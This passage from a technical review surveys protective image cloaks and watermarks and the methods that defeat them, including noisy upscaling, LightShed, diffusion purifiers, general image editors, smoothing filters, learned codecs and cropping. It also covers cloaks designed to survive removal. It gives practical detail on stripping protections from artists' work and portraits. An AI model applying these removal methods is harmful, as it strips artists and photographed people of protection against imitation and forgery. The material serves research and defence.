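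The Glaze team ran its own tests and agreed with part of the finding. Noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. The team compared the method to firing a shotgun at a picture and letting a diffusion model fill the holes. But the noise destroys the artist's own detail along with the cloak, so removing more of the cloak leaves less of the style to learn. According to the team, faces and textured or high-contrast work suffered most, while smooth, flat styles such as cartoons were the easiest to clean.

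Zhao, Duan and colleagues found the same limit with oil paint, and it gives textured art a real advantage. The team's first tests overstated this advantage because they used the team's own version of the upscaler. When Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team found that it produced better pictures and added the results to its page.

The Glaze team released version 2.1 immediately afterward, with what it called short-term changes against noisy upscaling. As evidence of stronger protection, the team published cleaned samples of photographs, textured art and flat-coloured art, and said that the effect varied considerably between artists. Hönig and colleagues accept that version 2.1 protects against the specific methods they described. Neither side reported a study in which judges assessed the new version.

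The remaining disagreement was about whether to offer such tools at all. The Glaze team took the paper to mean that an imperfect tool is worse than none, and compared Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. The team said that artists understand the risk and will cloak their pictures again when a new version appears. The paper's narrower warning is that an artist who trusts a weak cloak may publish work she would otherwise have kept back, and end up worse off than a cautious artist with no cloak.

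The comparison with virus scanners also fails for work already online, as it did with face cloaks. Hönig and colleagues stress that version 2.1 does not protect older pictures that somebody has already saved. Because their most successful methods used only tools older than the cloaks, they suspect that imitators could have been cleaning those pictures from the start.

Other tests soon extended the finding beyond the three best-known tools. *COPYRIGHTMETER* (2024) tested 17 protection methods for text-to-image models against a common set of attacks, and 16 did not withstand them.

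## Trained removers, general image editors and learned codecs, 2025 and 2026

The removers of 2023 and 2024 beat most cloaks, but their makers seldom established why. A remover may work because it discards whatever people cannot see, as the removal argument supposes. It may also work because it was trained on the output of one cloaking tool, or because it rebuilds each picture from what it has learned about ordinary pictures, which contain no cloaks. A more visible cloak can survive a remover that relies on the cloak being invisible, and keeping the cloaking tool secret deprives a remover of training examples, but neither helps against a good enough model of ordinary pictures.

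### Learning a tool's fingerprint

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had run public cloaking tools themselves to learn what face cloaks look like. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, did the same with tools for art, and trained a network that recognises a tool's traces and removes them. As Martin and colleagues describe it, the network suppresses what the picture shows and amplifies regular patterns of the kind that cloaks leave. From a cloaked picture x′ it produces a score for how likely the picture is to carry a cloak, an estimate δ̂ of the perturbation, and a cleaned picture

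x̂ = x′ − δ̂

A codec or a diffusion model discards some of the picture along with the cloak. LightShed instead predicts the cloak from the cloaked picture and subtracts it, so an exact estimate would recover the artist's original. This works whether or not people can see the cloak, as long as the network can predict it. Making a cloak more visible so that it survives compression therefore doesn't help against LightShed.

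In tests on Nightshade, LightShed flagged 99.98% of the protected pictures and none of the clean ones. The Nightshade experiments suggest that corrupting a common concept takes about 4,800 poisoned pictures. At LightShed's detection rate, a company that dropped every flagged picture would let about one of the 4,800 through. Some artists would be content with that, because a discarded picture does not train the generator, but filtering would defeat Nightshade's purpose of damaging the generator.

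Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also works against Glaze, and that a single trained network can recognise the perturbations of several tools. Glaze picks its target style partly at random, but its perturbations are evidently still regular enough for a network to learn. According to the LightShed website, the developers share their code only on request and for research, so a casual imitator cannot download it. A company with its own engineers needs only the published method and the public cloaking tools to build its own version. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster said that creative workers must learn that they are still at risk.

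A trained remover may work less well on some cloaks than on others. Pleimling and colleagues took the network that LightShed's developers had trained on Mist and used it to clean cloaked photographs of cats. They then taught Stable Diffusion a new word from each group of five cleaned photographs. In over 85% of comparisons, people preferred cats from uncloaked photographs to the cats it drew from the cleaned ones.

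Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist, but the evidence is thin. Fifteen participants judged 100 pairs across five treatments. They also showed no significant preference for uncloaked photographs over uncleaned Mist-protected ones. If Mist had little visible effect in this test, the poor pictures after LightShed may come from damage done by the cleaning rather than from a surviving cloak.

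### General image editors

Pleimling and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a remover needs to know anything about the cloak. They gave protected pictures to five ordinary image editors, which redraw a picture according to a written request, and asked for a cleaner version. Four of the editors are latent diffusion models, which add some noise to the picture's code and denoise it towards a picture that fits the request. The fifth is the image model in OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose design is not public. The editors ranged in age from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a model from 2025, so a remover at the end of 2026 can choose stronger ones. The researchers did not adapt the editors to any of the protections, which they tested in eight cases ranging from face and style cloaks to watermarks.

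One case was UnGANable, a cloak for portraits. To change a face with a GAN, an older type of image generator, a forger first searches for the code from which the GAN would reproduce the photograph. The forger then alters that code, for instance to change the expression, and generates a new picture. UnGANable disrupts the search so that the GAN reproduces somebody else. The table gives the share of faces that still matched the original person after the search, at a budget of ε = 0.06. Its last column converts the paper's fidelity score into the typical difference between a colour value and its uncloaked original, on the 0–255 scale.

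| Treatment of the cloaked photograph | Faces that match | Typical difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6 levels |
| Plain smoothing | 63% | 6 levels |
| DiffPure | 48% | 13 levels |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63% | 9 levels |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 64% | 7 levels |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 7 levels |
| FLUX | 76% | 7 levels |

The starting figure is 0% because Pleimling and colleagues had dropped every photograph that UnGANable failed to protect. Smoothing, which averages neighbouring pixels and involves no learning, then undid most of the protection. It did as well as two of the editors and better than DiffPure, so most of this cloak's weakness came from the fragility of fine detail. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 15 points higher than smoothing, perhaps because it has a better model of pictures, but the table shows its result with the best of eight prompts. Averaged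 over all eight, the match was 69%, six points above smoothing.

The same case allows a comparison between training on a specific cloak and general knowledge of images. Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pairs of cloaked and uncloaked photographs, which raised its result from 64% to 70%. Stable Diffusion 3 still did better without any training on the cloak. The comparison covers only one cloak, and a larger editor trained on pairs might have beaten both.

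The detector still found the PRC watermark in every smoothed picture. A generator writes PRC into the compact code while it makes the picture, so the mark is part of what the picture shows rather than a faint layer on top. FLUX cut detection to 26% and DiffPure to 28%, but DiffPure changed a typical colour value by about 21 levels, compared with 10 for FLUX. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much smaller model, left the mark detectable in 88% of pictures.

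Against Mist, FLUX did better than INSIGHT, the remover that works from a photograph of the picture. Pleimling and colleagues trained a generator on 19 cloaked works by Van Gogh and used an automatic classifier to identify the style of the results. The classifier ranked Van Gogh among its top three answers for 1% of the pictures without cleaning, 48% after INSIGHT and 75% after FLUX. However, it ranked him first for only 4% even after FLUX, and the paper's main comparison gives no figure for uncloaked paintings, so it is unclear how close the results came to full imitation.

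In the cat study, people judged that pictures from models trained on photographs cleaned by the GPT-4o editor matched the subject better than pictures from models trained on uncloaked photographs in over 80% of comparisons, which means the editor redrew the photographs as well as cleaning them. This suits someone who wants good pictures of a cat, but someone trying to imitate one illustrator's linework would also be training on the editor's.

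### Filters without any learning

Smoothing also worked against protections other than UnGANable. *Fragile by Design*, presented by Chen, Zhang and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested two standard filters on Anti-DreamBooth and three of its successors. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which evens out skin but leaves the outline of an eye sharp. A guided filter then restores edges using the cloaked photograph as a guide. Neither filter contains any information about faces or cloaks.

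Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the filtered photographs and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real person. A lower score means better protection, and the unprotected photographs scored 0.69.

| Protection | No cleaning | Two filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
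| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The filters restored all of the likeness that SimAC and DisDiff had removed, and about half of what Anti-DreamBooth had removed. When the caption described a different kind of portrait, 90% of the pictures generated under Anti-DreamBooth had no detectable face. Filtering cut this to 30%, compared with 13% for unprotected photographs. HF-ADB, which concentrates its changes in fine detail, left traces that were harder to remove, but it barely protected the face even before filtering.

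These figures describe a single person, although Chen and colleagues say that sample pictures of others looked similar. The filters restored the face but barely improved picture quality. On an automatic quality score where lower is better, pictures made from photographs protected with Anti-DreamBooth scored 37 before filtering and 36 after it. DiffPure lowered the score to 11, and pictures made from unprotected photographs scored 7.

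The threshold of visibility cannot explain this result, because the cloaks, which had a budget of about 13/255, left stripes and translucent patches that Chen and colleagues could see in the protected photographs. The filters weakened these marks because the marks varied quickly within areas that are normally smooth. The very crude knowledge that skin is smooth between edges was enough to undo much of the protection.

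### When the remover's model is a different one

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* uses a mismatch between the protector's surrogate model and the other side's model to remove the protection from an image. A perturbation that fails to fool an unfamiliar classifier stays in the file and can still fool the original model. A generator that the perturbation does not mislead, however, treats the image as ordinary content and rebuilds the scene in a new file, where the protection no longer works. Whoever has that file can then edit it with any model, including the one the protector had prepared for.

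The paper introduces two cleaners that use this effect. One retrains the encoder of a Stable Diffusion model so that it no longer responds to pictures as the protector calculated. The other, EditorClean, adds a little noise to the picture and reconstructs it with a diffusion transformer, whose architecture differs from the surrogate's. Both were trained on public pictures, without any cloaked examples.

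They tested the cleaners on 2,100 edits of pictures protected by PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist and three later methods, comparing each edit with the same edit of the unprotected picture. EditorClean improved the fidelity score by 3 to 6 decibels, cutting the average squared error to between a half and a quarter of its previous value. It also cut FID, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of pictures differ, by 50 to 70%. Earlier cleaners typically did about 2 decibels worse. Edits of the pictures cleaned by EditorClean came close to edits of the unprotected pictures but did not fully match them.

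Someone who uses a newer editor to brighten a downloaded photograph may strip its cloak without knowing it was there. The picture they then post is unprotected, and neither they nor the original owner has any sign of this.

### Purifiers and cheap transformations at equal cost

A stronger cleaner usually does more harm to clean pictures too, so comparisons between cleaners can mislead. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, dealt with this by comparing cleaners at matched levels of harm to clean pictures. In their setting, an AI agent looks at a web page with five products and chooses the one it was asked for. An attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent picks that instead, and the defender cleans the page before the agent sees it. This is the reverse of cloaking, where the defender alters the image.

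Lin and colleagues compared a diffusion purifier with JPEG, coarser colours and added noise, each set to lower the agent's accuracy on clean pages by no more than about three points. The attacker used a perturbation budget of 64/255, which is plainly visible, and designed the changes to survive JPEG, resizing, blur and noise. The agent chose correctly on 85% of the attacked pages with the diffusion purifier and on at most 40% with the simpler methods. The attack succeeded on 37 of 60 pages without any defence, so the simpler methods hardly helped.

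The diffusion purifier neutralised these visible changes because it had learned what natural pictures look like, and the changes did not resemble anything in an ordinary photograph. A method that targeted only changes too faint to see could not have done this.

At 8/255, where the changes are faint, the methods that need little compute did better. Lin and colleagues asked the agent questions about photographs that contained writing. The attack cut accuracy on the chosen photographs to 23%. Harsh JPEG compression restored it to 57% and the diffusion purifier to 88%, though they did not match the two methods for harm in this test. Shrinking the photographs to the size the diffusion model normally uses lowered the agent's accuracy on clean ones by 36 points, compared with 4 when the purifier worked on full-size tiles.

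They also tested the second step of the removal argument, that a codec gives a clean picture and its perturbed copy the same code. For each picture, they predicted the share of DCT coefficients that JPEG would round back to the clean version's values. A higher share correlated only weakly with better accuracy (0.19 and 0.26). By this measure, rounding back to the same code explains a small part of JPEG's effect.

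When the attacker knew the defence and optimised through it, accuracy fell from 40% to 8% with JPEG and from 88% to 58% with the diffusion purifier. A version of the purifier that added more noise kept 81%. Lin and colleagues treat these accuracies as upper limits, since a better optimiser might lower them further.

### How many bits a codec keeps

The removers so far combine compression, added noise and a model of images. Learned codecs make it easier to separate the effects of these three. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, placed three codecs in front of image classifiers: JPEG; ELIC, a learned codec that aims to stay close to the original at a low bit rate; and HiFiC, a learned codec also trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real photographs.

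Their main tests used photographs in ten easily distinguished categories and perturbations with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how often a vision transformer, a common type of classifier, still classified the photographs correctly. Its accuracy on clean photographs was at least 99% with every codec.

| Codec | Bits per pixel | Attack computed without the codec | Attack computed through the codec |
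|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% | – |
| JPEG | 0.78 | 56% | 4% |
| JPEG, harsher | 0.48 | 93% | 5% |
| HiFiC, higher rate | 0.43 | 92% | 6% |
| HiFiC, lowest rate | 0.15 | 98% | 8% |
| ELIC | 0.14 | 97% | 20% |

At nearly equal bit rates, JPEG kept 93% and HiFiC 92%, so in this test the number of bits mattered more than whether the codec had learned anything about perception. Räber and colleagues stress a wider gap, 56% for JPEG and 98% for HiFiC, as the benefit of compression that follows human perception, but the JPEG files in that comparison used five times as many bits. With ResNet-50, an older type of classifier, JPEG at the higher rate did as well as the learned codecs.

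JPEG at 0.35 bits per pixel already cut accuracy on clean photographs to 94%, whereas HiFiC at 0.15 still produced photographs that the classifier could recognise. Discarding bits removed the perturbation, and HiFiC could discard more of them because it had been trained to model natural pictures.

When an attacker computed the perturbation through the codec, classification accuracy on images compressed with HiFiC fell from 98% to 8%, consistent with Shin and Song's experiments with JPEG. Repeated compression seemed to help even against this kind of attack, with five rounds of JPEG keeping ResNet-50's accuracy above 90%. However, a later study by the same group found that this was largely because the attack failed to find useful gradients through so many rounds.

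### Rate, distortion and realism

Rate-distortion theory weighs the number of bits (the rate) against the average error (the distortion). Blau and Michaeli added realism, meaning how closely the statistics of a codec's outputs match those of natural pictures, and proved that there is a tradeoff among all three. At a fixed rate, a codec can improve its realism beyond a certain point only by increasing distortion.

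If a patch of grass has fine texture that varies by about 8 levels, and a codec has no bits left to encode it, the output with the least error is a smooth green patch. The missing texture gives it an average squared error of 64. Real grass is never smooth, so a realistic decoder draws new blades with the right contrast but in the wrong places. The missing texture and the invented texture each add 64, which brings the squared error to 128. Blau and Michaeli showed that full realism never requires more than twice the squared error of the least-error output.

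Designers set the balance in training by minimising

rate + λ × distortion − β × realism

where a larger β gives more convincing and less faithful pictures. A cloak hidden in the grass disappears either way, because the codec stored nothing about the texture it was hidden in. The two decoders differ in what the next model receives. One passes on a blurred picture unlike anything in that model's training, and the other passes on something that resembles a photograph.

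*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, using photographs from 1,000 categories and stronger attacks. MRIC and CRDR are learned codecs with adjustable realism. The table compares their low and high realism settings when images pass through the codec before ResNet-50 classifies them, again at 8/255.

| Codec and realism | Clean pictures | Attack computed without the codec | Strongest attack that took the codec into account |
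|---|---|---|---|
| MRIC, low | 52.8% | 49.4% | 12.2% |
| MRIC, high | 63.1% | 57.4% | 21.1% |
| CRDR, low | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high | 61.7% | 57.4% | 21.2% |

In every pair, higher realism went with higher accuracy. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a codec hard to attack because its output stays within the range of natural pictures and the detail it invents covers the attacker's noise.

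Part of the gain came from the realistic settings also being 10 to 16 points better on clean pictures. Measured as a share of clean accuracy, MRIC kept 23% at low realism and 33% at high realism under the last attack, and CRDR kept 19% and 34%. High realism still helped, but its advantage shrank when the attack ran for 400 steps instead of ten. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, CRDR was then down to 1.5% at low realism and 6.5% at high. Räber and colleagues also put the realistic version of CRDR in front of 11 classifiers already trained to resist perturbations, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

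When attacks ignored the codec, by contrast, CRDR removed the perturbation about equally well at either realism setting, keeping 44.1 of its 46.0 points at low realism and 57.4 of 61.7 at high. MRIC's decoder can turn the same stored code into a blurred or a realistic picture, so the extra realism cannot have removed any more information about the perturbation. Low realism made the picture harder to classify, and high realism repaired some of that damage.

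### From classifiers to cloaks

In these experiments, the codec defends a classifier, and accuracy stayed near its clean level when the attacker ignored the codec. Someone who cleans a published cloak with a codec that the protector never considered is in the same position as the defender in that case. HiFiC's 98% is therefore a better guide than its 8% to how such a cloak would fare, at least for faint perturbations.

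However, a protector can prepare for a codec that is already public. The survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) describes compression as a convenient defence, but one that is less predictable than a codec trained to resist perturbations and can weaken against adaptive perturbations. Learned codecs are also neural networks, so small changes to the input can disturb them. Räber and colleagues found that perturbations computed through such a codec gathered along the edges of objects. A codec cannot drop edges without spoiling the picture, and watermark designers in the 1990s put their marks in similar places.

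The bigger difference is that an imitator needs the brushwork and a classifier does not, which also limited DiffPure on art. At 0.15 bits per pixel, a codec replaces much of the fine texture with its own, and realism in Blau and Michaeli's sense requires only that the result look like pictures in general. A generator trained on such files might learn the codec's texture instead of the artist's brushwork. None of these experiments tested this, but the loss of paint texture with GrIDPure suggests that the problem would be worse for oil paintings than for flat cartoons.

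A generator can also pass on a remaining shift that is too small to change a classifier's answer, and the closest test on a real protective mark gave a weaker result than the tests on classifiers. SIREN adds a faint coating to pictures that a generator trained on them will reproduce, which lets the owner trace the misuse. Pleimling and colleagues cleaned SIREN's pictures with a remover built on a learned compressor, and the owner could still trace 59% of the generated pictures, compared with 10% after DiffPure and under 2% after FLUX. The compressor also kept the pictures closer to the originals than the other two did, so it may have discarded too little.

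If codecs work on cloaks, their speed would matter to anyone with a large collection of pictures. Räber and colleagues timed CRDR at 1.5 seconds for 100 pictures on one graphics card, or about four hours for a million. GrIDPure took two minutes a picture, so a million would take nearly four years on one card, although it was timed on pictures about five times as large.

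## Perturbations built to survive removal, 2023 to 2026

Protectors have to move first, but they can plan for removal when they compute the perturbation, and several groups have designed cloaks this way.

### Practising on damaged copies

The most direct approach is to include the expected processing when computing the perturbation, as Shin and Song did with a smooth version of JPEG and Athalye and colleagues did with random transformations. MetaCloak, a 2024 successor to Anti-DreamBooth, does this for portraits. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe MetaCloak's perturbations as robust to transformations and transferable to other models. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, however, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025)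 say that Anti-DreamBooth and MetaCloak depend on long optimisation against surrogate models, which takes a lot of computation and often makes the result specific to one model.

In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a cloak of this kind against vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In their scenario, somebody collects a woman's photos from social media, adds captions giving her name and relationships, and further trains a model on the captioned photos. Anyone with another photo of her can then ask the model who she is.

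The program adjusts each photo until the vector the model computes for it points in the opposite direction from the original photo's vector. At every step it first randomly blurs, crops, resizes or partly covers the photo, or adds noise. No colour value may change by more than 8/255. The table shows how often the trained model correctly identified the person in new photos.

| Photos used for training | Correct identification |
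|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94% |
| Cloaked | 2% |
| Cloaked, then resized | 3% |
| Cloaked, then JPEG at quality 75 | 17% |
| Cloaked, then JPEG at quality 50 | 24% |
| Cloaked, then DiffPure (100 steps) | 28% |
| Cloaked, then strong blur | 32% |

Blur did the most damage even though the program had practised on it. Part of the 32% may be chance rather than recognition, because after strong blurring the model tended to repeat what it had memorised whatever the picture, and the same name will sometimes be correct.

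The other figures may overstate the cloak's protection, because cleaning also destroys features that identify a person, and Miao and colleagues give no results for unprotected photos cleaned in the same way. Running DiffPure for 250 steps instead of 100 lowered the identification rate from 28% to 22%, which is hard to explain if the extra steps only removed more of the cloak.

The protector also had two advantages in these tests. The program computed each cloak on the same model that the opponent then trained, and nearly all the results are for a person who had cloaked all her photos. When a fifth of her photos were uncloaked, the identification rate rose from 2% to 51%.

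### Blurring the perturbation

*BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) is designed to resist a remover who knows nothing about the cloak but has a good model of ordinary pictures. Such a remover can search near the cloaked picture for the most probable one. If the original is more probable than its cloaked copy, the search can lead back to it. A lasting cloak therefore has to leave the picture about as probable as it was, and a cloak that is hard to see doesn't necessarily do that.

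They checked one part of this, the power spectrum, which records how strong a picture's patterns are at each level of fineness. In natural photographs, each doubling of fineness cuts the power to about a quarter. Cloaks that limit only the change to each pixel add too much power in the finest patterns, which many cleaning methods remove.

BlurGuard blurs the perturbation and leaves the picture itself sharp. A segmentation model, which finds the separate objects and areas in a picture, divides it into regions. The program then chooses a blur width σ for each:

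x′ = x + Σ over regions r of M_r × blur(δ, σ_r)

M_r is 1 inside region r and 0 elsewhere. The program first chooses the widths that minimise the largest gap between the two spectra,

max over levels of fineness of |log(power of x′ / power of x)|

and then keeps them fixed while it computes δ. For δ it uses PhotoGuard's encoder objective and adds ten times the same gap as a penalty.

A blur one pixel wide keeps about 93% of a wave 16 pixels long but only about 1% of the finest pattern a screen can show. The remaining changes are broad, so they survive JPEG compression better.

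Kim and colleagues cloaked 80 photographs with a budget of 16/255 and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tried seven ways of removing the cloak from each photograph, including JPEG, noisy upscaling, IMPRESS, DiffPure and GrIDPure, and counted the result that was worst for the protector. This is a much harder test than a single JPEG setting. The table gives the FID between edits of the protected photographs and edits of the originals, so higher scores mean more protection.

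| Cloak | LPIPS of the cloaked photo | Protection before cleaning | Protection after the best cleaner | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.34 | 202 | 92 | 46% |
| AdvDM | 0.36 | 256 | 98 | 38% |
| Mist | 0.35 | 234 | 91 | 39% |
| BlurGuard | 0.21 | 116 | 108 | 93% |

BlurGuard started with a much smaller effect, the weakest of the four, but kept 93% of it after cleaning and finished about 10% ahead of AdvDM. Its advantage therefore depends on someone cleaning the picture. Its lead was larger in a test where the editor repainted everything except the face, at 163 against 134 for the best rival. But in another test its score fell from 141 to 90 when the editor repainted areas whose shapes the protector had not prepared for.

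The spectrum penalty also misses some colour patterns, because the program averages red, green and blue before it measures the spectrum. A pattern that raises red by 8 levels and lowers blue by 8 adds nothing to the penalty, but a remover that examines the colours separately could still find it. None of the seven cleaners was designed specifically for BlurGuard. Kim and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could make pairs of clean and cloaked pictures and train a remover on them, as LightShed's developers did with other tools.

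*I2V-DETACH* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes Anti-I2V, a cloak against programs that turn a still picture into a video. To resist purification, Anti-I2V optimises the perturbation jointly in the frequency domain and in a colour space modelled on human vision.

### Aiming at the purifier

Yang and colleagues doubted that a perturbation could pass through a diffusion purifier intact. The purifier adds fresh random noise, and in their tests the variation among its outputs was much larger than the difference between a clean picture and its cloaked copy. Their method, AntiPure, computes a perturbation that makes the purifier itself work badly, rather than trying to preserve an existing cloak.

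A purifier is harder to attack than an image generator. The usual kind works directly on pixels and lacks the encoder that most cloaks exploit in Stable Diffusion. Nobody retrains it on the cloaked pictures, so they cannot corrupt what it has learned. It also redraws only the detail of a lightly noised picture, whose large shapes remain, so AntiPure can disturb little except fine texture.

It does this by adding two terms to the usual goal of raising the denoiser's error. For one of them, frequency guidance, the program cuts the purifier's prediction of the clean picture into small patches, applies the DCT to each, and changes the input to raise the average of the highest-frequency quarter of the coefficients. This leaves a regular grid of fine texture in the purified picture.

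At each step, a diffusion program gives the denoiser the picture's noise level, and the denoiser works out shapes when there is a lot of noise and texture when there is little. AntiPure's timestep guidance pushes the denoiser's output for a wrong noise level towards its output for the right one. The more alike the two outputs are, the less the noise level affects the cleaning.

The main tests used photographs of 50 people from each of two collections. Yang and colleagues cleaned the cloaked photographs with 40 iterations of GrIDPure and trained Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth. In the first collection, the likeness score of the generated faces was 0.69 for untouched photographs, compared with 0.64 for photographs cloaked with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.61 for those cloaked with AntiPure, both after cleaning.

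AntiPure protected better when the purifier ran for longer. In a separate comparison, Anti-DreamBooth protected better after 10 iterations, with a likeness of 0.60 against AntiPure's 0.64 (lower is better). After 40 iterations, AntiPure protected better, with 0.60 against 0.64. Someone trying to remove AntiPure by running the same purifier for longer would get a worse result.

These differences are small, and a picture with a likeness of 0.61 still resembles the real person. Yang and colleagues accept that AntiPure may not hide somebody's identity, and aim instead for generated pictures with enough faults for people to recognise them as fake. Some of the faults may come from the purifier. The comparison can't rule this out because it includes no uncloaked photographs that went through the same cleaning. After 40 iterations, the general quality score was almost the same for both cloaks.

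Lee and colleagues think that visible faults are the wrong goal. They found that earlier cloaks against video generators often made the videos flicker or lose quality while the person stayed recognisable. Their own perturbation, with a budget of 8/255, weakens the connections between each frame and the source picture and strengthens those between frames. The video then drifts away from the person in the photograph, which is more useful to somebody worried about a forged video of herself.

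AntiPure's main limit is that the protector must know the purifier. Its fine grid is also the kind of pattern that JPEG removes most easily. Yang and colleagues blame compression for the weaker results on the first collection, whose photographs were JPEG files. BlurGuard moves the change towards broad patterns and AntiPure towards fine ones, so preparing for one remover can weaken a cloak against another.

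### Starting from a compressed picture

Protectors could also compress the picture before adding the perturbation. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) found that this made perturbations more damaging to image classifiers. Compression discards detail that helps a classifier, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change its answer. In the paper's measurements, fewer points around a picture received the correct label under harsher JPEG settings.

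The size of the effect is uncertain. On ImageNet photographs, a one-step perturbation left the ResNet-50 classifier with 52% accuracy when applied to ordinary pictures and 33% when applied to compressed ones. But the default budget was 0.01 for the ordinary attack and 0.02 for the other, and compression alone also lowers accuracy. With equal budgets on a smaller set of 100 categories, the gap was modest:

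| Budget (0–1 scale) | Accuracy, ordinary picture | Accuracy, compressed picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% |

In this table the gap shrinks from four points to less than one as the budget increases, although Evans and colleagues write that it grows. The second picture differs from the original by both the perturbation and the compression error, so the total changes differ slightly even at equal budgets.

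A cloak has to survive the next compression. Suppose JPEG has stored a coefficient as 3 with a step of 16, so the decoded value is 48. If the protector raises it to 55, a website that compresses the picture again with the same table divides by 16, gets 3.4 and rounds back to 3, which erases the change. If the protector instead changes the stored number from 3 to 4, the change survives any number of identical compressions, but a different quality setting or a resize would disturb it.

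Evans and colleagues also tested the order that a cloaked picture usually goes through, perturbing the pictures first and compressing them afterwards, and accuracy rose from 23% to 46%. Their results are encouraging for an attacker who can alter a picture after its last compression, but an artist posting to a social network cannot do that.

### When the remover changes the settings

Many robustness tests use a few fixed strengths of JPEG compression, blur and noise, but someone who wants the picture can keep raising the strength until the cloak fails. Pleimling and colleagues show how quickly this can defeat the PRC watermark. When the image editor FLUX added noise at a strength of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then redrew the pictures, the detector still found 98% of the marks. At 0.15 it found 26%, and at 0.25 it found 0.2%. The typical change to a colour value rose only from 6 levels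 to 13.

The paper also describes building its own cleaners into two protection methods. For UnGANable, which cloaks portraits, the picture was run through the editor Stable Diffusion XL after each step of calculating the cloak, so that the next step started from a cleaned picture. The test used 17 faces whose ordinary cloaks the editor had already defeated. Three of the new cloaks survived, which the paper reports as 17%.

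SIREN, which lets owners trace pictures from a generator trained on their work, did worse. With FLUX in its training, the share of generated pictures they could trace fell from 99% to 0%.

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that cloaks able to withstand such editors are hard to make. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the optimisation failed in both cases. UnGANable's objective, which normally climbs steadily, stopped improving after four steps, and SIREN's training error rose when it should have fallen. The researchers also scored the new SIREN coating with the old version's detector, which had not been trained on it, so the coating might have scored zero even without cleaning. A better optimiser might still succeed, but protectors today have to use existing methods, and these did not work.

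### Broad marks and a small crop

Pleimling and colleagues found that VINE survived best. This watermark hides its message in broad, slowly varying patterns because editors mostly redraw fine detail. The team marked 1,000 pictures and set the detector to raise a false alarm on one clean picture in 1,000.

| Treatment of the marked picture | Share of marks still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
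| Smoothing | 1.000 |
| DiffPure | 0.991 |
| FLUX | 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.817 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.720 |
| Cropping 0.7% and enlarging to the original size | 0.066 |

FLUX had removed most PRC marks and nearly all of SIREN's, so VINE's detection rate of 0.878 is a success for broad patterns. Yet cropping 0.7% of a picture 512 pixels wide, which removes only one or two pixels along each edge, destroyed the mark almost completely. Pleimling and colleagues found that VINE's changes are concentrated at the borders, where they are visible in enlarged samples. Enlarging the picture after the crop also shifts the rest of it slightly, and the test does not separate this effect from the loss of the borders.

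The results were similar for Tree-Ring, a watermark that a generator writes into the random noise from which it makes a picture. FLUX left 79% of the marks detectable, and GPT-4o's image editor left 68%. UnMarker, a program built to remove watermarks, left 90% when it altered only the picture's frequencies and 18% when it also cropped a tenth of the picture.

VINE's failure does not necessarily extend to every broad perturbation, since a designer could spread the change over the whole picture. Pleimling and colleagues still consider broad patterns the most promising direction. But a cloak that does well against the latest editors can fail against cropping, which any phone can do. BlurGuard's tests used seven cleaners but no crop, and cropping and enlarging had already removed most of Mist's effect under DreamBooth.

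### What visibility buys

BlurGuard tests versions of its method with parts switched off, which show how protection after cleaning changes with visibility. Without the spectrum penalty, the protection score after the best cleaner was 29 at a budget of 4/255 and 114 at 16/255. The larger budget reduced the cloaked picture's similarity to the original (SSIM) from 0.91 to 0.69. The full method, which includes the penalty, scored 108 at a similarity of 0.93, so choosing where to put the change improved protection nearly as much as quadrupling its size.

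A further gain in survival does make the perturbation more visible. When Kim and colleagues combined BlurGuard with Mist's objective, the score after cleaning rose from 108 to 138, but LPIPS rose from 0.21 to 0.33. They also report that cleaning removed almost none of the protection at any budget from 1/255 to 16/255. This is less impressive at the smallest budgets, because a very faint perturbation provides little protection to begin with.

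These values are well above what most artists accept. In the Glaze survey, most artists accepted an LPIPS budget of 0.05, but only about a third accepted 0.2, which is close to BlurGuard's average of 0.21. The comparison is loose, because BlurGuard's figure comes from photographs and the score depends on the network used to compute it. Yang and colleagues measured AntiPure's portraits with two versions of LPIPS and got 0.14 from one and 0.28 from the other. An average score also doesn't show where the damage is. VINE's marks were visible along the edges even though its score was 0.007.

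A protector can limit visible perturbation to the part of an image that needs protection. In the test on faces, BlurGuard covered only the face, and the average LPIPS was 0.11. This suits someone worried about forged portraits, but not an illustrator, because a style imitator learns from the whole picture.

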